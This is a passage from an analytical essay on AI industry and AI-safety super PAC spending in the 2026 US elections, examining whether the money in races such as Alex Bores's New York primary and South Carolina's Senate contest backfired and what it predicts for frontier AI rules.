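NOTUS called Bores's defeat one of Leading the Future's first victories in a competitive election. He lost by four points, so he would have won if about 2,200 Lasher voters had switched to him. An $8 million campaign could easily have moved that many people. Bores also did worse than observers expected on the Upper East Side, part of which he represented in the assembly. But Bloomberg's $10 million or the endorsements from Nadler and Hochul could have moved as many votes.

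Separating these effects would require the campaigns' private data. The whole district is in one television market, so the comparison of neighbouring counties that Bouton and colleagues used is impossible. Mailings are more promising. If Leading the Future mailed some households and not others, almost at random, a survey of both groups could have measured the damage.

The attack may have helped the network by drawing its rivals' money into a safe Democratic seat. By late June, groups that favour safety rules had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, according to Rogelberg, and about two-thirds of that went to Bores. Leading the Future and its allies had put only about a third of their $22 million into attacking him. Leading the Future gained from any money that Public First would otherwise have spent on closer races, but not from money that donors gave only because of the attack.

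Kovacevich describes both sides' spending as partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future warned them that they would become targets if they pushed for AI rules without the industry's input, and Public First promised to help them if they did. A legislator who watched the New York race learned that both the threat and the promise were serious. To show that the threat worked, researchers would need to find that fewer legislators sponsored AI safety bills than before, or that the bills were weaker, in states where the industry hadn't also lobbied harder.

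Leading the Future didn't claim much credit. When Axios asked about the result, Vlasto said only that the group would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took the lack of celebration as a sign that the group knew it hadn't caused the defeat. The group may also have had little reason to celebrate Lasher's win.

### Did friendly money hurt Bores too?

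Bores asked Democrats to reject candidates who served AI billionaires, and then benefited from spending by Anthropic and the crypto billionaire Larsen. His opponents pointed this out repeatedly. At the June debate, Lasher accused Bores of telling voters "half the story" by leaving out that spending. Schlossberg said Bores was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic" and that his proposed regulation would be "a dream come true" for tech companies. Leading the Future made the same accusation in its ads.

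Bores answered that the fight was between two ideologies, not two companies. This describes the policy dispute fairly, but it takes longer to explain than the accusation of being "bought and sold". The accusation also came from fellow Democrats, whom primary voters were more likely to trust than a super PAC with Republican donors.

Wood's experiments on hidden donors suggest that this could have lost Bores votes, because the Public First super PACs had named hardly any donors by early April. But Wood's participants saw no ads paid for by the hidden donors, whereas in Manhattan the money bought millions of dollars' worth of favourable publicity, which could have outweighed any embarrassment.

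No public poll asked voters whether they knew about the money behind Bores or minded it, and none told a random half of its respondents about it to see whether his support fell. Even a sharp fall would have to be weighed against the votes he gained from the ads that the money paid for. If he lost more votes than he gained, the spending that the attack provoked on his behalf would have helped the attackers.

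## What AI money won and lost in the 2026 elections

New York's 12th District drew more AI money than any other race in 2026. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, according to Sataua (2026) in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*.

Most of the AI money went to primaries. Sledge found that the two main networks had put $50.7 million into primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores. By late October, only 5% of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The November defeats that made headlines are therefore poor evidence of how well most of the spending worked.

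### Quiet wins in the early primaries

Texas, North Carolina and Illinois held primaries in March. In Texas, at least seven candidates for Congress had together received more than $2.8 million in support by the middle of the month, according to The Texas Tribune. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican arm, accounted for over three-quarters of it and concentrated on seats with no incumbent running. Three of its candidates soon had their nominations, including Chris Gober and Jessica Steinmann. Steinmann's ad, which didn't mention AI, promised to "promote and advance American innovation", support the police and make life more affordable.

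In North Carolina, Leading the Future spent $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout, a Republican, while groups that favour safeguards spent more than $1 million on Representative Valerie Foushee, a Democrat. Both won their primaries.

AI and crypto groups were less successful in Illinois. Their ads there mostly promised to stand up to President Trump, but their spending still became what Fortune (2026) called a "lightning rod". Leading the Future supported Jesse Jackson Jr., a former congressman, who lost. The crypto network Fairshake spent more than $10 million opposing Juliana Stratton, who still won the Democratic nomination for the Senate.

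Jackson was an exception. By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future backed had won their primaries and two had yet to face theirs, according to a CNBC article reposted by the Office of Rep. Lieu. Public First had backed candidates in 11 races and lost only with Bores. Yet in late June, Fortune concluded that AI companies were "getting very little in return" for their spending. The win records and Fortune's conclusion could both be accurate, because many of these candidates would have won anyway.

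Tom Sell, a Republican in west Texas, took 40% of the vote in the first round, more than double any rival's share, before American Mission had spent anything on him. The group then spent about $579,000 in the opening weeks of his runoff.

Gober's win is better evidence that the money helped. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him in a crowded primary for an open seat, where ads are unusually likely to persuade voters.

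Even where the money decided a primary, the industry may have gained little on policy. Brian Roberts, a government professor at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that the groups were backing candidates who already agreed with them, to "elect kindred spirits". Electing such a candidate changes a vote in Congress only if the runner-up would have voted differently, and in a Republican primary in Texas the runner-up may well have favoured light regulation too.

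At least one candidate campaigned against AI money and won. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He attacked AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money in his campaign for the state senate and won in June, Axios reported. His win shows that a Republican can make that argument and still win, but not that the argument gained him votes.

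### Data Center Darline

The industry's most expensive defeat in a competitive general election came in South Carolina. Darline Graham, a Republican, took over the Senate seat of her late brother, Lindsey Graham, in July 2026 and had to defend it in November. Trump supported her for the nomination, which she won in a runoff.

American Mission and the pro-data-centre super PAC Building the Future spent $4.8 million on her, by Sataua's count. White puts the AI money at nearly $4.1 million across the runoff and the general election. Either sum is far more than AI groups spent in any other competitive general election race.

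In an August debate, Graham said, "We need to build data centers." Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, began calling her "Data Center Darline" and set up a website under that name. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes an ad that linked Graham's position to her funding, claiming that data centers were "bankrolling her campaign, so they get no regulations". According to Rouhandeh, the group behind the ad, Government That Works PAC, was itself a dark money group.

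A New York Times/Siena poll published on 28 October had the candidates tied at 48%. Andrews won by 51.1% to 46.7%. The Sumter Item's *Democrat Annie Andrews wins US Senate election in South Carolina* (2026) described the result as "shattering decades of Republican dominance".

This race had more of the conditions for a backfire than any other in 2026. The funder had an obvious interest in the result, the candidate had publicly taken its side on an unpopular subject, and her opponents had a memorable nickname and the money to spread it. Researchers would still have to separate the damage done by the spending from the damage Graham did to herself. Andrews could have used the nickname after the August debate without any AI spending, but the spending let her add that Graham had been bought.

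At roughly $200 per net vote, the estimate used earlier for television ads, $4.8 million would gain Graham 24,000 votes. If turnout was about 1.7 million, as in the 2022 midterm, that would add 1.4 percentage points to her margin. The spending would have backfired if the accusation about her funding led more than seven in every thousand voters to switch from Graham to Andrews. For the accusation to cost Graham the seat, about 29 in every thousand would have had to switch.

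Seven in a thousand is quite plausible for an accusation that Andrews's side repeated for weeks, but twenty-nine is a lot to attribute to the funding alone, when voters were also hearing about data centres, prices and a war. The spending may well have hurt Graham, but she probably would have lost without it. Both thresholds would be lower if the ads were less effective than average, and some of the money went to the runoff, where it couldn't directly win votes against Andrews.

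### Other contested races

AI groups spent much less in the other close contests. The table combines figures from White and Sataua, including money spent in primaries.

| Race | Leading the Future network | Groups favouring safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Graham (R) | – | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
| Montana, 1st District | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | – | Flint lost by about 6 points |
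| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Buckhout (R) | $612,000 against Buckhout | Buckhout lost by about 3 points |
| Florida, 25th District | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Moskowitz won by 5.1 points |
| Colorado, 8th District | – | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | – | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R) | Marques lost |
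| Nebraska, Senate | – | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Ricketts won by 6.6 points |

The Guardrails Alliance paid for the ads against Buckhout, and the Public First network paid for everything else in the third column. In Colorado, a super PAC funded by crypto billionaire Chris Larsen also spent $977,000 in the primary on Manny Rutinel, the Democrat who beat Evans.

Party explains these results much better than AI money does. Democrats ran in six of the seven races and won all six, regardless of which network backed them. In Florida, Public First's Republican arm outspent Leading the Future's Democratic arm by more than three to one and lost. Public First celebrated the industry's defeats, but the Republicans it backed in Florida and Alabama lost the same night.

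A separate conservative group, Alliance for a Better Future, fared worse than either network. It spent just over $1 million on the Republican Senate candidate in Michigan, $810,000 on Susan Collins in Maine and smaller sums on one candidate each in Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

### Two ways to misread the results

Safe seats inflated Fairshake's final win rate. Its spokesman told a crypto newsletter that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that Fairshake had won all 74 races where its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. About half of its money had gone to losing candidates.

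The AI networks' record has the same problem. Leading the Future's Democratic beneficiaries include Representative Ritchie Torres, who holds a safe Democratic seat in New York. According to Stan, the network spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats.

The Democratic wave, by contrast, makes the win-loss record understate the effect of pro-AI spending. Democrats flipped at least seven Senate seats, and NBC projected that they would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). A group that backed Republicans in close races that year was going to lose most of them, however good its ads were. Rouhandeh calculated shortly before the election that pro-AI groups had spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats.

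AI may have contributed to the Democratic wave. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) argues that anger over data centres helped Democrats win, and the lopsided local votes on data centres make that plausible. Vice President JD Vance instead blamed the war with Iran. *The Year of the Veteran* (Tazelaar, 2026), from the veterans' group VoteVets, agrees with him, arguing that voters punished Republicans for the war's effect on petrol and grocery prices. VoteVets had an interest in that explanation, since it had spent the year making the same argument in support of Democrats. Even if Chow is right, anger at data centres could have hurt Republicans just as much without AI super PACs.

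### A rough comparison with other Republicans

A better test would compare Republicans backed by AI money with Republicans who had no such support, matched by incumbency and how competitive the seat was. Researchers could measure how far each candidate's margin fell short of Trump's 2024 margin in the same state or district, then check whether the shortfall was larger in the group backed by AI money. Nobody appears to have published this analysis.

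The Senate results allow a rough comparison with 2024. Silverman and Frank, in *Annie Andrews Beats Darline Graham, Delivering South Carolina Shock*, give Trump's 2024 margin in South Carolina as 17.9 points. The other 2024 margins below come from the official results. Where only the winner is given for 2026, the Republican lost, so the swing against Republicans must be larger than Trump's margin.

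| State | Trump's margin, 2024 | Republican Senate candidate, 2026 | Swing against Republicans | AI super PAC money for the Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina | 17.9 | Lost by 4.4 | 22.3 | $4.8 million |
| Kansas | 16.1 | Lost | Over 16.1 | $81,000 |
| Texas | 13.7 | Lost | Over 13.7 | None |
| Iowa | 13.2 | Lost | Over 13.2 | $171,000 |
| Nebraska | 20.5 | Won by 6.6 | 13.9 | $274,000 |

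There were also huge swings against Republicans in states where AI groups spent little or nothing, so most of the swing in South Carolina probably had nothing to do with AI money. The spending could still have backfired by several points, because South Carolina's swing was 8.4 points larger than Nebraska's. But Ricketts was an established senator facing an independent, while Graham had been in office for a few months and faced a Democrat. Graham's brother also won by only 10.3 points in 2020, so Trump's margin may be too high a baseline for anyone in the family.

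House races suggest the same thing. Citation Needed's *Elections* lists races in which AI companies' executives and other industry donors gave directly to candidates but AI super PACs did not spend. Two Republican incumbents on that list, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Mike Lawler of New York, lost competitive races. Their defeats look much like Flint's in Montana. If AI super PACs' support badly hurt Republicans, those without it should have done noticeably better, and there is no sign of that in these few cases.

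A full comparison would still face the selection problem, because groups may spend money to help candidates who are already losing support. Researchers could partly correct for this by comparing candidates who had similar poll numbers before the spending began.

### The funders pull back

Leading the Future had plenty of money left when it cut back. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported on its reserves in July. By late October the network still had $34 million, according to Sataua, and had spent only $7.4 million on general election races. It finished with just over $20 million left.

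After the New York primary, a person familiar with the group's strategy said it was unlikely to attack another candidate as heavily as it had attacked Bores, according to a news report reposted by Encode.

Campaign finance and industry observers told Sledge that the super PACs had realised how unpopular AI had become. One of them, Rick Claypool of the watchdog Public Citizen, said the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". That may be right, but a funder that didn't fear a backfire could have made the same choice, because money usually has more effect in primaries and a group can save what it doesn't spend for the next cycle. Lawmakers may also take a group's threats more seriously when it has $20 million to spend.

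In early October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. He was mostly judging other people's spending, although Charles (2026) treated the remark as a confession in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*. OpenAI says in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it has given nothing to super PACs or candidates. Altman spoke a month before the general election, so he can't have been reacting to its results. His remark also doesn't show that the spending backfired, since it may have had no effect.

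Leading the Future lost more when Greg Brockman stopped donating. The group had said that he and his wife Anna would give $50 million, half in 2025 and half in 2026, but the second half never came. In June, Brockman told OpenAI's staff on Slack that he felt terrible about the group becoming "so much of a distraction for people here" and had no plans to give more, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The public learned of this only at the end of September.

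The message from OpenAI's president was about his colleagues, not voters. OpenAI employees had criticised the donation as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) credits them with his retreat. In July, a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which opposes Leading the Future.

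A funder's regret is weak evidence about voters, because donors hear from employees, friends and reporters far more often than from undecided voters in South Carolina. Donors may stop giving because they are embarrassed at work, even if every ad is gaining votes. A donor's satisfaction is no stronger evidence, so the generosity of Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz doesn't show that the ads worked. Leading the Future's private polls and ad tests would be much more informative.

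Brockman's experience shows that political spending can hurt a funder without changing any votes. His donation caused trouble inside his company and led some employees to pledge $200,000 to the other side. That is tiny compared with the $25 million he had already given, but Leading the Future also lost the second $25 million it had been counting on.

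## What the evidence predicts for frontier AI rules

The AI networks intend to keep spending. After the midterms, Leading the Future promised a "multi-cycle effort", as Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, reports. If the network keeps opposing strong rules for frontier models, its money will turn voters against its own side only if all of these premises hold:

1. Most voters want such rules.
2. They learn who is paying for the campaign.
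3. They hold the money against the side it helps.
4. They care enough about the subject to change their votes.
5. The ballot offers an alternative they can accept.

Even if all five conditions for a backlash are plausible, few votes may be at risk. Suppose 66,000 of the 100,000 voters in an election want more regulation of AI. Say 30% of those learn who funds the ads, and a quarter of that group resents the candidate who benefits. If one in ten of the resentful voters would change their vote over it, and 60% of those find another candidate acceptable, the candidate loses about 300 votes. At the earlier estimate of $200 per net vote, replacing them would take $60,000 of television advertising. If half of the resentful voters cared enough to switch, the candidate would lose nearly 1,500 votes, which would cost about $300,000 to replace.

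Only the 66% figure comes from a poll. The real loss could be larger than this estimate, because people who follow AI policy are probably more likely both to know who is paying and to care. The estimate also leaves out counter-mobilisation, which can hurt a funder even if hardly any voters know its name.

### Support for AI rules

Voters want more regulation of AI in general. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 66% wanted more in October 2026 and 12% wanted less. Navigator is a progressive polling project, but Rasmussen Reports, a pollster that Republicans tend to prefer, got a similar result. Its *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* put support for government regulation at nearly two-thirds of voters in September. Most voters also told Reuters/Ipsos that they wanted new regulations,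 according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don’t Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026).

*Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reports a higher figure. In an October survey of 2,980 Americans by the University of Southern California, 76% said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, as did 68% of Republicans and 73% of daily AI users. The question makes it easy to criticise the government, which may have raised the figure.

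Rogelberg cites an NBC News poll from March in which 57% of voters said AI's risks outweigh its benefits. That question measures worry, not support for rules. In Navigator's poll, 57% of people who love AI still wanted more regulation of it.

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the poll question closest to frontier safety. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September, about eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government, with little difference between the parties. But hardly anyone would oppose human control in principle. The question doesn't mention a law, a cost or a company that would have to comply, so it can't show how many people would still support incident reports or outside audits after hearing a campaign against them.

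Leading the Future did try campaigning against the rules themselves. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* describes an early ad against Alex Bores arguing that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" and crush innovation. Leading the Future then concentrated on his old job at Palantir, which suggests that the argument against the rules wasn't working on Manhattan Democrats, though it might do better in Texas.

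### Data centres, jobs and dangerous models

Much of the public anger at AI in 2026 was about data centres, which a law like the RAISE Act doesn't address. A voter who fears a higher electricity bill has no particular reason to care whether OpenAI reports a safety incident to the state.

Election reporting often blurs AI and data centres together. Gage writes that 56% of voters told NBC's exit pollsters that "AI and data centers" were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the same question as covering only AI data centres, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) words its own exit poll finding the same way. If the narrower wording is right, the 56% figure is almost no evidence of how voters view frontier rules.

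Navigator asked people to pick their two greatest concerns about AI from a list. The most common choice was safety and security, at 44%, followed by the economy and society, at 35% each. The 44% may overstate concern about the risks that frontier rules address, because the safety option covered scams as well as cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity. Many people who chose it may have been thinking of scam calls. The economy option combined job losses with a stock market crash. Frontier safety laws deal with some cyberattacks and weapons, but wouldn't prevent job losses.

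The parties divide more over data centres than over AI safety or regulation. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated members of Congress from 1, an AI sceptic, to 5, an AI booster. Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but their averages on safety and on regulation were close. That closeness makes a bipartisan safety law easier to write, but it gives voters who want such a law little reason to switch parties.

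An opponent can still use anger about data centres in a fight over model safety. The ad against Darline Graham in South Carolina warned of "no regulations", which voters could take to mean regulations of any kind. A funder that objects only to audits of frontier models may be blamed for the price of electricity as well.

### Whether voters will know and mind

Ad disclaimers rarely show that AI money paid for an ad, and by 2026 several groups were working to tell voters when it had. Bleeding the Future's *Stop AI From Buying Our Elections* says that more than 50 organisations have joined its call for politicians to reject Leading the Future's money. Bleeding the Future's website attributes the super PAC to "ChatGPT & Palantir", although the donors it names are individuals such as Greg Brockman and Joe Lonsdale. This is unfair to the companies but shrewd, because ChatGPT is far better known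 than Brockman.

No published poll shows how many voters in any 2026 race knew where the AI money came from. The share was probably tiny in most of the House primaries that the networks entered, but it must have been much higher in New York's 12th District and in South Carolina, where opponents talked about the money for weeks.

Voters who do learn of the industry's spending are likely to be suspicious. In the survey that Millman describes, 71% of Americans said they did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society in developing data centres, and 59% said the same of the national government. When Navigator asked people to pick the three bodies they would most trust to regulate AI, 21% included AI companies. But people who distrust a company won't necessarily vote against the candidate it supports, and in the disclosure experiments distrust mostly weakened attack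 ads without reversing their effect.

Distrust could also hurt the candidates whom Anthropic's employees support. Gage distinguishes the Public First network from groups she calls AI populists, such as Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, which want to make the industry's money a political liability. All ten candidates whom those two groups opposed in the general election lost. Most were Republicans in a Democratic wave, and Gage warns that the effects of the money and the wave are hard to separate. The wave can't explain the defeat of Jimmy Gomez of California, who was a Democrat, but a single race is weak evidence.

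### How much AI weighs in the vote

Pollsters get wildly different answers about the importance of AI because they ask different questions.

| What the poll measured | Reported by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The single most important issue facing the country (NBC News, October) | Reason | 3% chose AI data centres |
| The top five issues for the president and Congress (October) | Navigator Research | 21% included AI, 61% inflation and the cost of living |
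| The importance of 39 issues to more than 6,000 people (Blue Rose Research, by June) | Rogelberg | AI ranked 29th but had risen the most |
| Factors in how people had voted (NBC exit poll, November) | Gage | 56% called AI and data centres crucial or major |

The exit poll probably overstates the effect, since voters can call as many issues as they like a major factor. The 3% figure understates it, because a concern can matter without coming first, and many who put the cost of living first may have been thinking partly of data centres. Neither figure measures how many people voted differently because of AI.

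CBS found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their own area and still voted Republican, so the issue apparently didn't outweigh party for them. Reason reported that Democrats who featured data centres in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. That may be because Republicans had also turned against data centres, leaving Democrats nothing to attack, or because Democrats in difficult districts were more likely to raise the subject.

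Newsweek counted 13 AI boosters among the first 15 House Republicans to lose. Boosters aren't rare in the party, so this count needs to be compared with the share of boosters among the Republicans who survived.

All of these polls cover AI as a whole or data centres. Rules for frontier models must matter less to voters than either, since they are only one part of the subject. The premise that voters care about these rules is therefore the weakest in 2026, but that may change. The share of people in Navigator's polls who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August, 16% in September and 21% in October. A serious accident involving a frontier model could raise that share much further in a week.

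### Whether there is anyone else to vote for

In a general election, the alternative candidate usually belongs to the other party, and few voters see either party as the obvious choice on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted Democrats more on the subject, 21% trusted Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen found a significant Democratic advantage the same month, so question wording seems to matter here as well. Either way, to act on those views, a Republican who wants frontier rules and dislikes AI money would have to vote for a Democrat they disagree with on nearly everything else.

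Primaries remove that obstacle as long as another candidate has a chance. Ballot measures remove it completely, because a voter who resents the "no" campaign can vote "yes".

### How Fairshake won in 2024

An industry can lose votes and still get the policies it wants if it frightens lawmakers. The crypto industry's 2024 campaign is the main reason to take this possibility seriously.

Coinbase, the payments company Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz supplied most of the money for Fairshake and its two sister super PACs, one for each party. The three committees spent more than $130 million on congressional races, and their ads almost never mentioned cryptocurrency. Sledge describes the model as raising a huge sum, then using it to punish the industry's opponents and reward allies, or possible allies, in both parties.

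Katie Porter was an early target of Fairshake, which spent about $10 million on ads portraying her as a bully and a hypocrite about corporate donations. She had said fairly little about crypto. In California's March 2024 Senate primary, in which the top two candidates advance regardless of party, she finished third with about 15%, more than a million votes behind Steve Garvey, the Republican who took second place. At $200 per net vote, $10 million would have bought about 50,000 votes, so Porter would almost certainly have lost without the ads, particularly because the Democratic front-runner, Adam Schiff, had paid for ads that raised Garvey's profile among Republicans.

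Sherrod Brown was a more important opponent because he chaired the Senate committee that handles banking and had blocked bills the industry wanted. Fairshake's Republican arm spent about $40 million promoting his challenger in Ohio, Bernie Moreno. Brown lost by roughly 206,000 votes, or 3.6 points. At the same rough price per vote, $40 million would have an effect of 200,000 votes, almost the whole margin. But all sides together spent close to half a billion dollars on the race, so each ad surely had much less effect than average. Brown also ran far ahead of his party in a state that Donald Trump carried by 11 points.

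Fairshake still claimed credit for Brown's defeat. White recalls it saying, "Thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." The network also boasted of a 91% win rate. It had spent about $10 million each on two Democratic Senate candidates, Elissa Slotkin in Michigan and Ruben Gallego in Arizona, who both won. By the time the new Congress met, Fairshake had more than $100 million for the next elections.

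The industry then got much of what it wanted:

- In May 2024, two months after Porter's defeat, 71 House Democrats voted for a bill on crypto markets that their leaders on the relevant committees opposed.
- In April 2025, Congress repealed a rule that would have made some decentralised crypto services report their users' trades to the tax authorities.
- In July 2025, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which created federal rules for stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold the value of a dollar.
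- The same month, the House passed a second market bill with 78 Democratic votes.

Republicans controlled Congress in 2025 and Trump supported the industry, so some of this would have happened without Fairshake. The Democratic votes are better evidence of its influence. The GENIUS Act needed 60 votes to advance in the Senate, and 18 Democrats, including Slotkin, Gallego and Schiff, supported it on final passage. Nobody has determined how much each of their possible motives mattered. They may have feared an attack, been grateful for past help or hoped for more, had constituents who owned crypto, or thought that some rules for stablecoins were better than none. Several of them had also blocked the bill in May until they won changes, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were badly frightened.

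Even a slight fear of industry attack can deter a lawmaker from supporting a rule. Suppose a lawmaker thinks there is a one in fifty chance that an industry will attack them over a bill, and that an attack would cut their chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. The expected loss is only 0.4 points, but on a technical bill few voters follow, supporting the rule may gain the lawmaker even less.

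AI companies would find crypto's strategy harder to copy than it looks. In 2024 most voters had no strong opinion about crypto rules, and no rival network was ready to defend the lawmakers the industry targeted. By Gage's count, groups favouring AI safeguards or opposing the industry outspent the light-regulation side in 2026 by $44.4 million to $27.9 million. Rouhandeh, who sorted the groups differently and stopped counting before election day, found that the industry's side had spent more, by $29 million to $21 million. Even by Rouhandeh's count, a lawmaker threatened by Leading the Future can expect a lot of help.

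### What lawmakers have done since June 2026

White said in an NPR story, carried by Michigan Public before the New York primary, that whichever network won would use its victories as "sort of a threat towards other candidates". Bores lost on 23 June. If his defeat frightened members of Congress, the effect should have appeared in the following months.

It did not appear in the bills they introduced. On 23 July a bipartisan group led by Jay Obernolte and including Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Its requirements for the largest developers include independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Much the same duties made Bores a target. By September, members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026,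 *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

Sponsoring a bill carries little political risk, however, and some of these bills, including the FRONTIER Act, would give the industry something it wants. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the act would stop states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Leading the Future says it supports a national framework, so sponsoring such a bill hardly defies the group.

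Preemption is a better test, and the debate over it has moved away from what the industry wants. In June, House Democrats rejected Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft, which would have preempted state laws for three years, within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). On 19 November, two weeks after the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption", under which a federal law would override weaker state laws but leave stronger ones in force. That is nearly the opposite of what a company seeking relief from state rules would want. Trahan's party had just won the House, which probably explains the change better than anything the super PACs did.

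Targeted politicians haven't sounded intimidated either. Bores said that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI", though he was unlikely to say that it had silenced him. Bot Mutiny takes the quotation from The Intercept. Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, whom groups opposed to the industry attacked heavily, moved towards his critics. He had welcomed data centres as lieutenant governor, but in the Senate he sponsored a bill to stop households from paying for the grid upgrades that data centres need. So pressure from the industry's opponents may have changed at least one senator's behaviour, though the change didn't save his seat.

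*A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis showing that Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races ran ads against tech companies or data centres. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) notes that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Governors can sign or veto state AI laws, but these three made promises about buildings and electricity, and they could still be friendly to AI developers on model safety.

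Successful deterrence is hard to observe because it consists of bills that nobody introduces. Colorado weakened its AI rules while the public was asking for more regulation. The state had passed a broad AI law in 2024, and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement that mostly requires companies to give notice when they use AI. The pressure there came from lawsuits rather than election ads. Nobody seems to have compared states in a way that would isolate the effect of election money.

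On balance, the evidence since June suggests that lawmakers, especially Democrats, are more willing to regulate AI. That evidence is much stronger on data centres than on frontier models, and little of it shows the effect of the spending itself.

### A preemption clause in Congress

Events in Congress in 2025 came close to a natural test of quiet politics. In May the House passed a huge tax and spending bill containing a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who had voted for it, later said she hadn't known the ban was there. Governors, state legislators and children's safety groups then campaigned against the ban, and on 1 July the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. In November Republican lawmakers were looking for another way to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They considered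 adding preemption to the annual defence bill, but the final version left it out.

Leading the Future didn't exist when the Senate voted, so fear of its ads didn't affect either result. The episode suggests that attention has more effect than money on whether a clause like this passes.

Voters could easily miss a future clause, because the dispute may come down to how broadly courts read the word "developer." Lobbyists will follow the wording closely. OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia spent a combined $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025, and Anthropic more than quadrupled its lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026, to $1.56 million. These companies don't all want the same clause, but each has the money to track the drafts.

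If Congress passes preemption as a small part of a larger bill and it gets little national coverage, industry spending probably won't backfire, and the final text will probably stop states from setting stricter rules for frontier developers in at least some areas. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) notes that Democrats will hold both chambers from January 2027, which makes any such clause less likely to pass but doesn't remove the companies' advantage in negotiating its wording. Trump would also have to sign the bill.

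This prediction is wrong if Congress quietly passes a clause like Trahan's, which leaves every stricter state law in force. The prediction doesn't cover a clause that becomes national news, as the 2025 ban did, and open industry advertising for preemption could well backfire then.

### A primary against an author of AI rules

Bores's defeat is the obvious model, but it is only one unusual race. The prediction applies to a Democratic primary in which an AI industry network spends at least $1 million attacking a candidate who wrote rules for frontier models, and another serious candidate is running.

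In a Democratic primary, industry attack ads will probably take some votes from a candidate who supports AI rules, because ads persuade more people in primaries than in general elections. The ads will also attract opposing money, and voters will hear who the donors are. The target is about as likely to win as to lose. Either way, the industry will probably gain little on policy, since 74% of Democrats in Navigator's poll want more regulation of AI and a rival candidate has a strong incentive to agree with them. The most likely backfire is the one that may have happened in New York, where the target became better known and the winner supports the same rules.

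The prediction is wrong if most of the candidates attacked this way have lost to opponents of frontier rules by the end of the 2028 primaries. That would mean the strategy works much better than the New York case suggests.

Industry spending on positive ads for a little-known candidate in an open Republican seat should help the candidate a little. Few voters will learn who paid for the ads, and there is no attack for them to resent.

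### A state ballot measure on AI

No state's voters appear to have decided a ballot measure on safety rules for frontier models yet. A ballot campaign would make its funders unusually easy to identify. California, for example, requires ads about ballot measures to name a committee's largest donors, and AI companies would have to spend openly against a rule that applied to them.

AI companies opposing a ballot measure would also start far behind. Opponents of Proposition 40 overcame resentment of billionaires with trusted allies and a plausible argument that the measure would hurt ordinary people. AI companies would need both, but most people wouldn't notice any harm from incident reports and audits. Companies could warn that they might keep their newest models out of the state, much as Uber threatened to stop its service, but daily users of AI support regulation nearly as much as everyone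 else. If Anthropic paid for the "yes" campaign, its rivals could at least say that one AI company was writing rules for the others.

A ballot measure regulating frontier AI would probably pass even if the companies opposing it spent several times as much as its supporters. The companies' ads would still be more likely to narrow the margin than widen it, because spending on ballot measures usually helps the side that spends. Losing the vote would therefore not necessarily mean that their campaign had backfired.

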